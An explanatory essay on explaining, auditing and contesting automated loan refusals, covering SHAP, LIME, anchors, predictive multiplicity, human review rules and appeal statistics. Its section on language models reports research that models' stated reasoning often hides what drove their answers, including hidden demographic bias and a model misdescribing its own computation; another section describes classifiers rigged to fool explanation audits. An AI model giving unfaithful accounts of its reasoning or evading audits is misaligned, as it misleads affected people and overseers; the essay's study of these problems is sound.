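The best-known feature attributions use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's output and a baseline output. The calculation starts from the baseline, puts in her values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages over all orders:

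φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and S runs over every group of features that excludes i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S take her values and the rest take their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Three features have only eight possible groups, but thirty have more than a billion, so most software estimates the attributions by sampling.

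Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division with three attractive properties: the attributions add up to the difference being explained, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature more effect. The proof doesn't determine what to compare the applicant with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, and v contains the baseline.

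The lender's score is a weighted sum, so the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between her value and the baseline. For income, with a baseline of 3,500 euros, that is 0.5 × (3.0 − 3.5) = −0.25. Suppose the lender can compare her with either the average applicant or the average of those who narrowly passed.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt payments | Missed payments | Her score |
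|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: 3,500 euros, 15%, 0.2 missed payments | 1.84 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.64 | 0.70 |
| Narrowly passed: 4,500 euros, 20%, 0.8 missed payments | 1.61 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.70 |

Both rows add up, but they give different main reasons. When she is compared with all applicants, the main reason is the missed payment, and she can spot the mistake. The main reason becomes her income when she is compared with those who narrowly passed, many of whom had missed payments too.

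American lenders have this choice. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations of Regulation B include both comparisons among the ways to select reasons. In their simulation of credit files, one declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her delinquency was the main reason. When the comparison group had payment histories more like hers, the main reason became her use of revolving credit, even though her file and the model were unchanged.

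*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison group to fit the question the explanation is meant to answer. This is sensible, but it lets the lender decide what the question is. The letter should therefore name the comparison group next to the list of recorded facts. That list shows the missed payment whichever comparison group the lender chooses.

#### Features that travel together

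Lenders also have to decide how to fill in the features missing from S, and a bad choice can lead them to credit a feature the model never used. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a hypothetical moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. The data also record whether applicants are good at lifting, but the model ignores this. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it attributed 0.05 to his lifting, the same as to his sex.

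The cause is the correlation between sex and lifting in the invented data, where every good lifter was a man. This version of SHAP fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. A common variant called KernelSHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and it attributed 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. However, it can test the model on combinations of features that no real person has. KernelSHAP is still more useful to someone who suspects discrimination, because the first version makes a rule based only on sex look partly reasonable.

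#### The same calculation twice

Random sampling can also change an explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and repeated the explanation five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 people as the baseline. On a credit dataset with 10 features and one type of neural network, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A more careful sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. Two people with identical files could therefore receive different main reasons by chance.

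This was one of the worse results. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in 96–97% of runs of the same type of network. Even where the ranking changed, the attributions barely did. Several features had nearly equal values, so a small change was enough to reorder them. A lender that checks only whether the numbers are stable would miss these changes in ranking. Summarising the baseline sample into a few clusters made the rankings more consistent across runs, but the top three features were often different from those obtained with the full data.

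Running the calculation for 9,000 test applicants took about 24 hours on a single graphics card, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. A lender therefore has time to repeat the calculation before sending a refusal, and can report features as tied when their order keeps changing between runs. The three-feature formula needs no sampling once the lender has fixed the baseline.

### Rules and readable models

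An anchor is a rule that is sufficient, or nearly so, for the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the method in 2018, two years after LIME. The program looks for a short list of conditions that the applicant meets and then samples similar cases that meet them too. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, the precision of a rule B is

prec(B) = the probability that a sampled case gets her decision, given that it satisfies B

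One candidate rule for the applicant is that the lender refuses people with an income of at most 3,000 euros and at least one missed payment. The only exceptions are people with incomes near 3,000 euros and hardly any debt. If the lender would approve 4 of every 100 sampled cases that fit the rule, the rule's precision is 96%. The rule is easy to understand and includes the missed payment.

Another candidate is "an income of at most 3,000 euros and debt payments of at least 20%". It may be just as precise, because the lender refuses nearly everyone who fits it, whatever their payment history. The exceptions have a clean record, an income between about 2,770 and 3,000 euros, and debt payments between 20% and about 22%. The applicant is one of them once her record is corrected, so she could receive a rule that is wrong in her case even though it holds for nearly everyone else who fits it.

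Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The lender could print its model's formula as a points table: applicants start with 10 points, gain 5 for each 1,000 euros of monthly income, lose 1 for every 2% of income that goes on debt, and lose 8 for each missed payment. The pass mark is just under 14. The applicant has 7 points, and would have 15 without the missed payment. She can check this and test any other change herself, without a baseline, neighbourhood or sampling.

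Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, because a separate explanation of an opaque model is always partly wrong. The strongest objection is that some problems need complicated models for accurate predictions, though a simpler model often loses little accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in even a linear formula if it has hundreds of significant features.

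### Checking an explanation against the model

The most direct test of fidelity is to change the input and run the model again. If the letter mentions 4,373 euros, the lender enters that income with everything else unchanged and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval. It should also enter 4,300 euros and confirm that the model still refuses. The test must use the version of the model and the data that produced the refusal, because European law requires an account of what the company actually applied.

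For LIME, the lender can compare the line's predictions with the model's on new variants near the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues define LIME's fidelity as the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Even when the average is low, an error at a single point can change the decision. At an income of 4,190 euros, LIME's line predicts 0.80 and the model predicts 0.785, a small difference that reverses the decision.

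Checking the sum of an attribution isn't enough, because both rows of the table above add up to exactly 0.70. Sudjianto and Burakov make the same point about their own method. An exact sum shows that the attribution accounts for the chosen comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison was appropriate.

A sanity check tests whether an explanation depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image classifier's learned constants with random ones. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced nearly the same picture. These methods were mostly tracing the outlines of objects, so their pictures would look convincing for any classifier, even a broken one. A lender can run a similar check by randomizing its model's constants and seeing whether the explanations change. It can also build a test model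 that uses only one feature, as Merrick and Taly did, and see whether the explanation method identifies that feature.

Comparing several methods is common, but the results are harder to interpret. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. This figure is self-reported, so it shows that practitioners notice the problem but doesn't measure how often methods conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) argues that practitioners have little evidence about which explanation to trust when methods conflict, and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

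Two explanations can disagree and both be accurate. For example, the nearest counterfactual may concern income while the largest attribution belongs to the missed payment. A conflict should prompt a rerun of the model with each claimed reason changed, which takes almost no effort.

### When the lender prefers one explanation

A lender that wants to avoid complaints could compare the applicant with those who narrowly passed, tell her that her income was too low, and still pass every fidelity test. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking", from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, for choosing true explanations that suit the decision-maker.

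A dishonest company can go further and rig the model. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial variants of a record, which often look unlike any real person's record. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that detected these variants. One classifier decided by race on real records but used a harmless feature on artificial ones, so the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. An auditor can make this trick harder by testing the model on real records, or on pairs of realistic records that differ in a single respect.

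In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) left an unfair model unchanged and searched for short lists of rules that could be shown to the public in its place. The rules had to match most of the model's decisions but treat groups more equally than it did. They found such lists for data on income and on reoffending. These lists can pass a fidelity test that measures only overall agreement with the model, because the disagreements can be concentrated among the people whom the model treats unfairly. An auditor should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group.

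Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Their main reason is that there is no single correct explanation. The provider chooses the method, its settings and the baseline, and the recipient cannot show that another choice would have been better.

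The argument is strong where the applicant has only the letter. It is weaker if she or an auditor can run the model, because they can then check a counterfactual without trusting the company. Huang and Grote favour letting people submit their own queries, but only a limited number, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information. The lender would then no longer choose which facts the applicant sees, though what she finds may not be enough to overturn the refusal.

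### Language models that state their own reasons

A lender could also give the whole file to a large language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The applicant would easily understand the reasons, but the model generates them one word at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match what determined the decision. Researchers call such a match "faithfulness", which is fidelity applied to a model's own account. Most of them study the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

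The problem has been known since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts that these features changed the models' answers without a corresponding change in the stated reasoning.

Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to the hinted one. The share of those cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this among extensive evidence of unfaithful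 reasoning, but adds that reasoning models do better than others.

A hiring experiment is closer to the applicant's situation than a multiple-choice test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen résumés that differed only in details indicating race or gender. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, such as its culture and selectivity, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of black and female candidates. This bias was not apparent in the models' stated reasoning, so a rejected candidate who read it would have seen a discussion of his skills and experience.

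*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, and that the training method predicted faithfulness better than the model's size did. It also cites a finding that a common kind of training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without hurting accuracy. A lender that switches to a more accurate model therefore can't assume that the reasons in its letters are now truer.

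Even a high score would be limited evidence for lending, because researchers already know to look for the hints they plant. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes the ability to acknowledge hints from faithful reasoning in general. The lender also cannot judge the reasons by whether the decision was right, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between an answer's faithfulness and its correctness. However, less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, so uncertainty could help a lender choose which cases to check more closely.

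Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into it, rewording it, and replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same despite the mistakes or the filler, the model probably didn't depend on what it wrote. These tests show whether the text affected the answer, but not whether the reason it gives is true, which is what the applicant wants to know.

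*Position* (2026) describes a method that is more useful to her, which is to change the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the decision changes accordingly. If a model refused her and wrote that the missed payment was decisive, the lender deletes the missed payment and runs the model again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was false or incomplete. The lender should then vary details that the reasoning left out, such as her name. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the lender needs to run each version many times, and a small bias will show up only across many applicants.

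### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by studying its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the activations that corresponded to race and gender. When they neutralised those patterns while the model was running, the gap in interview rates fell below 2.5% and usually below 1%. This is better evidence about the cause than the model's stated reasoning, because changing the suspected factor changed the decisions, although the researchers already knew to look for race and gender.

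Producing a complete account of one decision is much harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method, which the tracing showed it had not used. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model had done.

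A credit file is far longer than a sum, and a lender that rents a language model over the internet usually can't see its activations. For now, interpretability is best suited to developers and auditors who suspect something specific, such as that a model has used race. Removing the missed payment and running the model again is a quicker and more reliable way to find out whether it led to the applicant being refused a loan.

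## Challenging a decision and reviewing it

A true explanation tells the applicant how the lender reached its decision. To get the refusal overturned, she also has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she should do this using the lender's own standards, because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court. A lender that wants to be consistent should give way when shown evidence that it broke its own rule. This approach doesn't cover complaints that the rule itself is unjust, which may be legitimate but need different arguments.

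### Wrong by whose standard

Let x be the applicant's true features and x̃ what the lender's file says about her. The model's decision is d̂, where 1 means approval and 0 refusal. The decision that the true probability of repayment would give at the lender's threshold is d, and y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A decision is

normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ y

epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x)

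A loan refusal is normatively contestable when the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable when her true features put her above the threshold.

A refusal can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants who each score 0.67, and their files and probabilities are accurate. The 67 who would have repaid can contest their refusals on normative grounds but not on epistemic ones. Freiesleben and colleagues treat normative error as the stronger ground for reversal, but nobody can identify those 67 in advance. They mention an applicant who would win the lottery and repay, even though all the evidence at the time of the decision suggested otherwise.

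They also define two weaker claims. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision for some set of features close to the applicant's. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if the probability it gives is wrong for some set of features close to hers. Most models are wrong somewhere, so neither claim is enough to overturn the decision to refuse her.

### When an explanation offends common sense

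Many researchers hope that people will catch errors by comparing explanations with common sense, an idea that Selbst and Barocas developed in 2018. Freiesleben and colleagues give a good example, using a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. Their model rejected an applicant who had requested 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, an explanation method, also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Both results conflict with common sense, because asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a better risk.

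The researchers deliberately let the model, a decision tree, overfit, so it learned chance patterns in its training data. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The example therefore illustrates such a conflict but does not show how often a lender's model would produce one.

Even a real conflict doesn't prove that this applicant should have got the loan. If two people are alike enough that they should get the same decision, and the model treats them differently, one decision must be wrong, but it may be the other person's. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a model that has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should refuse everyone below 0.5. The model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so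 it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

Someone with a 0.20 chance of repaying gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while a neighbour with a 0.26 chance gets 0.52 and is approved. (The published example puts the neighbour at exactly 0.25, where the model still refuses, but the argument works at 0.26.) The person who was refused is right that the model treats nearly identical people differently. But the mistake was approving the neighbour, and her refusal is still correct because only one in five people like her repay.

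A conflict with LIME proves even less. For someone at x = 0.60, the model's estimated probability falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would report the falling estimate accurately, and the person could rightly object that it runs the wrong way. But every decision within 0.1 of that person is correct, and only the probabilities are wrong. Even to conclude that the probabilities are wrong, the person needs LIME's line to fit well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of that feature's own contribution across the sampled variants.

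The intuition must also be sound. Any threshold separates people who are almost identical. Given the missed payment on her record, the lender would refuse the applicant at an income of 4,372 euros and approve her at 4,373, even if the model contained no error.

The argument is weaker for anchors. An anchor can conflict with a belief that certain facts are sufficient for approval, and Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that there is an error somewhere nearby. But if the belief is correct and those facts are true of the applicant, the lender should have approved her. The paper's counterexample avoids this because its rule covers only people below 0.5, while the person in question is at 0.55. A correct rule that covered her would show that the decision was wrong, even without the anchor. But few applicants could prove such a rule, since even a very high salary may not be sufficient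 for someone with large debts.

### A false record

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity and neglected evidence that would overrule the decision. The applicant has the most straightforward kind, a wrong feature value, because a stranger's missed payment was counted as hers. Without it, her score is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82 and approval.

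The theorem behind this conclusion assumes that she proves her true features differ from the recorded ones, and that the model's decisions are right whenever the data are. The second assumption is strong. Her corrected score exceeds the pass mark of 1.386 by only 0.114, so if the ideal weight for income were 0.46 instead of 0.50, her score would be 1.38 and the refusal would be correct.

The lender matches records by name, which is another reason for doubt. If strangers' missed payments were also attached to its past loans, the model learned how repayment relates to recorded missed payments rather than actual ones. Random mix-ups like these usually make a feature look less predictive than it is, so the 0.8 points may understate the effect of a real missed payment.

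Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a lender could reject the premise only by questioning the model it relies on. This is a good answer to the lender, even though it doesn't prove that the applicant would repay. The lender approves everyone else with an income of 3,000 euros, debt payments of 20% and no missed payments, so it has no reason to refuse her unless it is prepared to reconsider those approvals.

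The reviewer should correct all the errors together, including any whose correction counts against the applicant. If her debt payments turned out to be 23% of her income, her score without the missed payment would be 1.35 and the refusal would stand.

Lenders should therefore tell applicants what information they used about them and let them try the model with other inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. The applicant could enter a clean record, see 0.82, and know that it was worth collecting proof. The proof may be hard to get, because she has to show that she didn't miss a payment on an account she never had. The creditor that reported the missed payment probably has the date of birth and address that would settle the question. In the United States, a credit agency generally has 30 days to investigate such a dispute.

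### Twenty models and one applicant

Suppose a second applicant finds nothing wrong in his file. He can still ask whether he was unlucky in the lender's choice of model, since models that perform well enough can disagree about the same person. This problem is called predictive multiplicity. A Rashomon set is a group of models that come from the same process and data and perform well enough, but differ in choices such as the seed (a number that determines the random steps). Unless the lender has a good reason to think its own model is better, it has no grounds for trusting that model's prediction over the others'.

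The developer trains 20 such models and runs the second applicant's file through each. Thirteen refuse him and seven approve him. Freiesleben and colleagues take the smaller share:

θ̂ = min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

Either approval or refusal is epistemically correct for him, so either the 13 models that refuse him or the seven that approve him are wrong. At least 35% of the models therefore get him wrong.

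If the lender picked a model at random from all those its process could produce, the estimated chance of picking one that decides his case wrongly would be at least 35%. If the majority of models are mistaken, the chance would be 65%. The 35% figure isn't his chance of repaying. It also isn't the probability that this particular refusal is wrong, because the lender has already chosen its model, and that model's decision is either right or wrong.

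Twenty models are a small sample. Seven approvals out of 20 give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59% for the share of models that approve him. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that their estimate is too low on average when the sample is finite.

A more basic limit is that the smaller of two shares can never exceed one half, so the lower bound cannot show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues include predictive multiplicity among the grounds for reversal, but the number alone is a better reason to review a decision than to approve the application automatically. If the lender approved everyone its models disagreed about, it would probably take on more risk than it had chosen to.

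The calculation also assumes that the data are correct. The first applicant's uncorrected file includes someone else's debt, and all 20 models might return a refusal because of it. The lower bound would then be zero, even though the refusal was based on an error.

A reviewer should look at the probabilities as well as the votes. If all 20 lie between 0.78 and 0.82, the second applicant is a borderline case and the models nearly agree about him. If they range from 0.50 to 0.95, the training data contain little information about people like him, and the reviewer has more reason to look for other evidence.

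Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to report this disagreement to the people affected. The lender should sample the models at random, without regard to the person's features, so that it can't search for models that support its decision. They concede that this is expensive, because every model in the set must meet the same standards for performance and fairness. However, the lender could train one set for each version of its model and use it for every refused applicant.

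### Facts the model left out

A decision can follow from the recorded facts and still be wrong because relevant facts are missing. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if the model didn't consider it and it would change the correct decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and a version history. A borrower who was refused a loan might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job.

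They base this on the principle of total evidence, discussed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, that people should form their beliefs using all the available evidence. They also prove that an ideal model with additional features makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than an ideal model without them.

That result is of limited help in a dispute because it assumes that the decision-maker has the additional facts about everyone and knows how to weigh them. An applicant chooses what to send, and may include the new contract but leave out a letter warning of redundancies. The lender probably has no statistics on people with a new contract and a missed payment, so the applicant has to argue that the contract makes enough of a difference, and a reviewer has to judge whether she is right. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often becomes a negotiation.

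They still recommend letting people submit evidence about factors the model did not use, especially when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is uncertain. The second applicant is a good candidate for this if his 20 probabilities are far apart.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote point out that even a counterfactual that mentions the right feature may be only part of a case. Kyle Behm was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To claim discrimination, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that he scored badly because of his bipolar disorder, and that the disorder was irrelevant to the job. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show this. Someone with the same counterfactual but no such reports might have no case.

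In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps only if he knows enough medicine to see this. Freiesleben and colleagues would call his diagnosis overruling evidence.

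A person could use the limited number of queries that Huang and Grote propose to test suspicions that the deployer would rather not test. If one answer shows that changing only her race would have changed the result, she could rely on it even if some other change was "smaller". Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, and more to overturn the decision. Evidence of predictive multiplicity fits this lower standard for review well.

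The limit would not stop people from reconstructing the lender's formula. It has only four constants, so four well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them if the answers contain exact probabilities. Rounded answers also reveal a lot. From 0.67 with the missed payment and 0.82 without it, anyone can calculate that a missed payment lowers the score by about 0.81 points, close to the true figure of 0.80. The lender would reveal much less by answering only "approved" or "refused", though the applicant would learn less too. Extraction is a more serious concern for a company selling a large model than for a lender with such a short formula.

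People who know how a model works may also game it, by changing what the model measures without lowering their actual risk. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people find this easier, so gaming could increase inequality over time. How serious the problem is depends on the feature. An applicant might move a debt into a relative's name for a month, but she can't easily fake years of punctual payments.

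The greater difficulty is that the proposal leaves so much work to the individual. She has to suspect the right problem, use her few queries well and recognise a useful answer. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows his own life but not which part of it is relevant. They suggest giving her a case worker who knows the field, the model and previous disputes. This would help, but somebody has to pay for it, and a case worker employed by the lender would have divided loyalties.

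### A review that can change the answer

The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention when they contest certain automated decisions, but it does not specify what the human has to do. The Colorado General Assembly's act does, by defining "meaningful human review" with five requirements that are easy to apply to the applicant's case.

| What the act requires of the reviewer | In the applicant's case |
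|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | The reviewer can grant the loan. |
| Considering relevant, available primary evidence | The reviewer gets the creditor's account record and compares the date of birth and address with hers. |
| Training to conduct the review | The reviewer knows that a record matched by name may belong to someone else. |
| Not defaulting to the system's output | The reviewer does not presume that 0.67 is right. |
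| Enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, categories of input and principal factors | The reviewer knows that the missed payment cost her 0.8 points. |

The requirement to consider primary evidence matters most here, because even a conscientious reviewer who only reran the formula on the same file would get 0.67 and confirm the refusal. The act also requires developers to give deployers instructions for human review where applicable, which makes it harder for a lender to blame the company that sold it the model.

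The right has a large exception, because the deployer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. According to PYMNTS, the adopted rules spell out when a company may decline a request. A lender might plausibly say that a full review costs too much for a very small loan, and few people would go to court over a loan that small.

The act treats correction separately. On request, the deployer must tell the applicant how to correct factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data, and the exception for commercial reasonableness does not apply to that duty. But the act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The applicant can dispute the missed payment, but she can't demand a new score as a correction. If the lender corrected her file but declined to review the decision, she would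 still be refused the loan.

Even the right to correction may be of limited use for credit data. Legal 500 reports that financial institutions at the October hearing supported exempting consumer reports, which would leave consumers with the federal procedure for disputing errors.

Earlier drafts of the rules went further than the act. The October draft would have required deployers to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data, according to National Law Review. The August draft gave them 45 days to complete a review, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions*. Another law firm, Seyfarth, said the review in that draft was a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. The adopted rules have replaced both drafts, but a lender can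 follow these practices whether or not they are required.

Speakers at the hearing also disagreed about how to judge a review, and some asked whether the test should be its independence and quality or whether it changes the outcome. The outcome is a poor test, because a careful reviewer who receives mostly correct refusals will uphold most of them. Independence and training are better signs, but a company can document both without its reviewers catching any errors. A lender could check by planting files with known errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, among the cases it sends to reviewers and counting how many they find.

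### Reviewers who follow the model

Such a check is worth running because people who work with an AI system often accept its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further and made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

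A reviewer may need more than a better explanation. The same letter that helps the applicant find the missed payment could persuade a reviewer that the refusal was well founded, because the reviewer sees a plausible reason and doesn't know, as the applicant does, that the payment isn't hers.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate and shift the blame to the person operating it. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

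More recently, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer who has only the model's inputs will seldom outperform it, so review is more likely to help when the reviewer also has relevant information that the model lacked, such as the creditor's account record.

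When a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw its recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, though people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A lender could apply this by showing the reviewer the evidence before the score.

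None of these experiments reproduces an appeal. Most participants were helping to make a first decision and had no applicant telling them that the system was wrong. A specific complaint may make reviewers more alert, or they may discount it because the applicant wants the money. A lender could find out how its own staff react by planting errors in the cases they review.

### What people want from an appeal

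Experiments on appeals have mostly measured whether people find them fair, not whether they correct errors. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several designs for appealing against social media moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants feel more in control or see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision and questioned the use of automation, the system's consistency and the purpose of moderating content. Most of these objections would not fit on a form that only lets people report incorrect facts in the record.

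In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) presented 267 people with a loan scenario and got a more encouraging result. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision, and explanations improved their view of the information they received. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

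Yet participants in Lyons and colleagues' *What's the Appeal?* (2022) preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result when choosing between review processes. The studies don't necessarily conflict, since people may want a human to review their appeal without being reassured by one who supervises the original decision. Participants also associated the fairest process with the best chance of a favourable outcome, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether reviewers get cases right.

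### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Few people appeal, even where appeals often succeed. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials that patients appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval that year, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so we can't tell from these percentages how many of the other denials were wrong.

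KFF's totals also don't show what AI contributed, because insurers deny claims for many reasons, including missing paperwork and services that a plan doesn't cover, and the totals don't separate decisions that involved an algorithm. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families alleged that UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short care after hospital stays, and that about 90% of the resulting denials that people appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because it excludes denials that nobody appealed.

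Appeals are far more common on online platforms, where a complaint may take only a few taps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and forbids them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. By the European Commission's count, users have challenged about 165 million decisions this way and platforms have reversed nearly 50 million, or 30%. These figures combine decisions made by software and by human moderators, so they don't show which are wrong more often. Platforms have to tell each affected user whether they used automated means, so they should have the information to publish separate reversal rates.

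## Turning corrections into changes to the model

When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the lender knows that one decision was wrong, but not what to fix. Retraining fixes only some of the possible faults, which include an error in a record, a wrong label (the outcome attached to a past loan for training), a feature the model lacks, a flaw in the model itself, and a bad rule that people set.

Suppose the lender upholds 40 complaints in one quarter and its reviewers note the cause of each.

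| Cause | Example | Complaints | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record, from name matching | A stranger's missed payment in the applicant's file | 26 | Match on date of birth and address as well as name |
| Wrong record, other causes | A clerk typed an income of 2,000 euros instead of 3,000 | 5 | Correct the entry and find out how the error got in |
| Wrong label | The lender marked an earlier loan as defaulted, though the borrower had repaid it | 3 | Correct the outcome in the training data and retrain |
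| Missing feature | A signed contract for a better-paid job | 4 | Ask every applicant for this fact, or send such cases to a person |
| Faulty model | The formula underrates people with hardly any debt | 1 | Refit or replace the formula |
| Faulty rule | The threshold is as strict for a 300-euro loan as for a 30,000-euro one | 1 | Change the lending policy |

The 26 cases in the first row all involve payment histories from one data supplier, which the lender attaches to applicants by name alone.

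A reviewer can classify most complaints by cause by correcting the file and running the formula again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the error was in the record. If it doesn't, the applicant may have raised a relevant fact that the formula doesn't use. If the formula already used every relevant fact, the reviewer can compare its prediction with how similar borrowers repaid. A clear gap indicates a problem with the model or the labels used to train it. If the prediction matches those outcomes but the decision still looks wrong, the problem is the threshold or another policy, which a developer should not settle alone.

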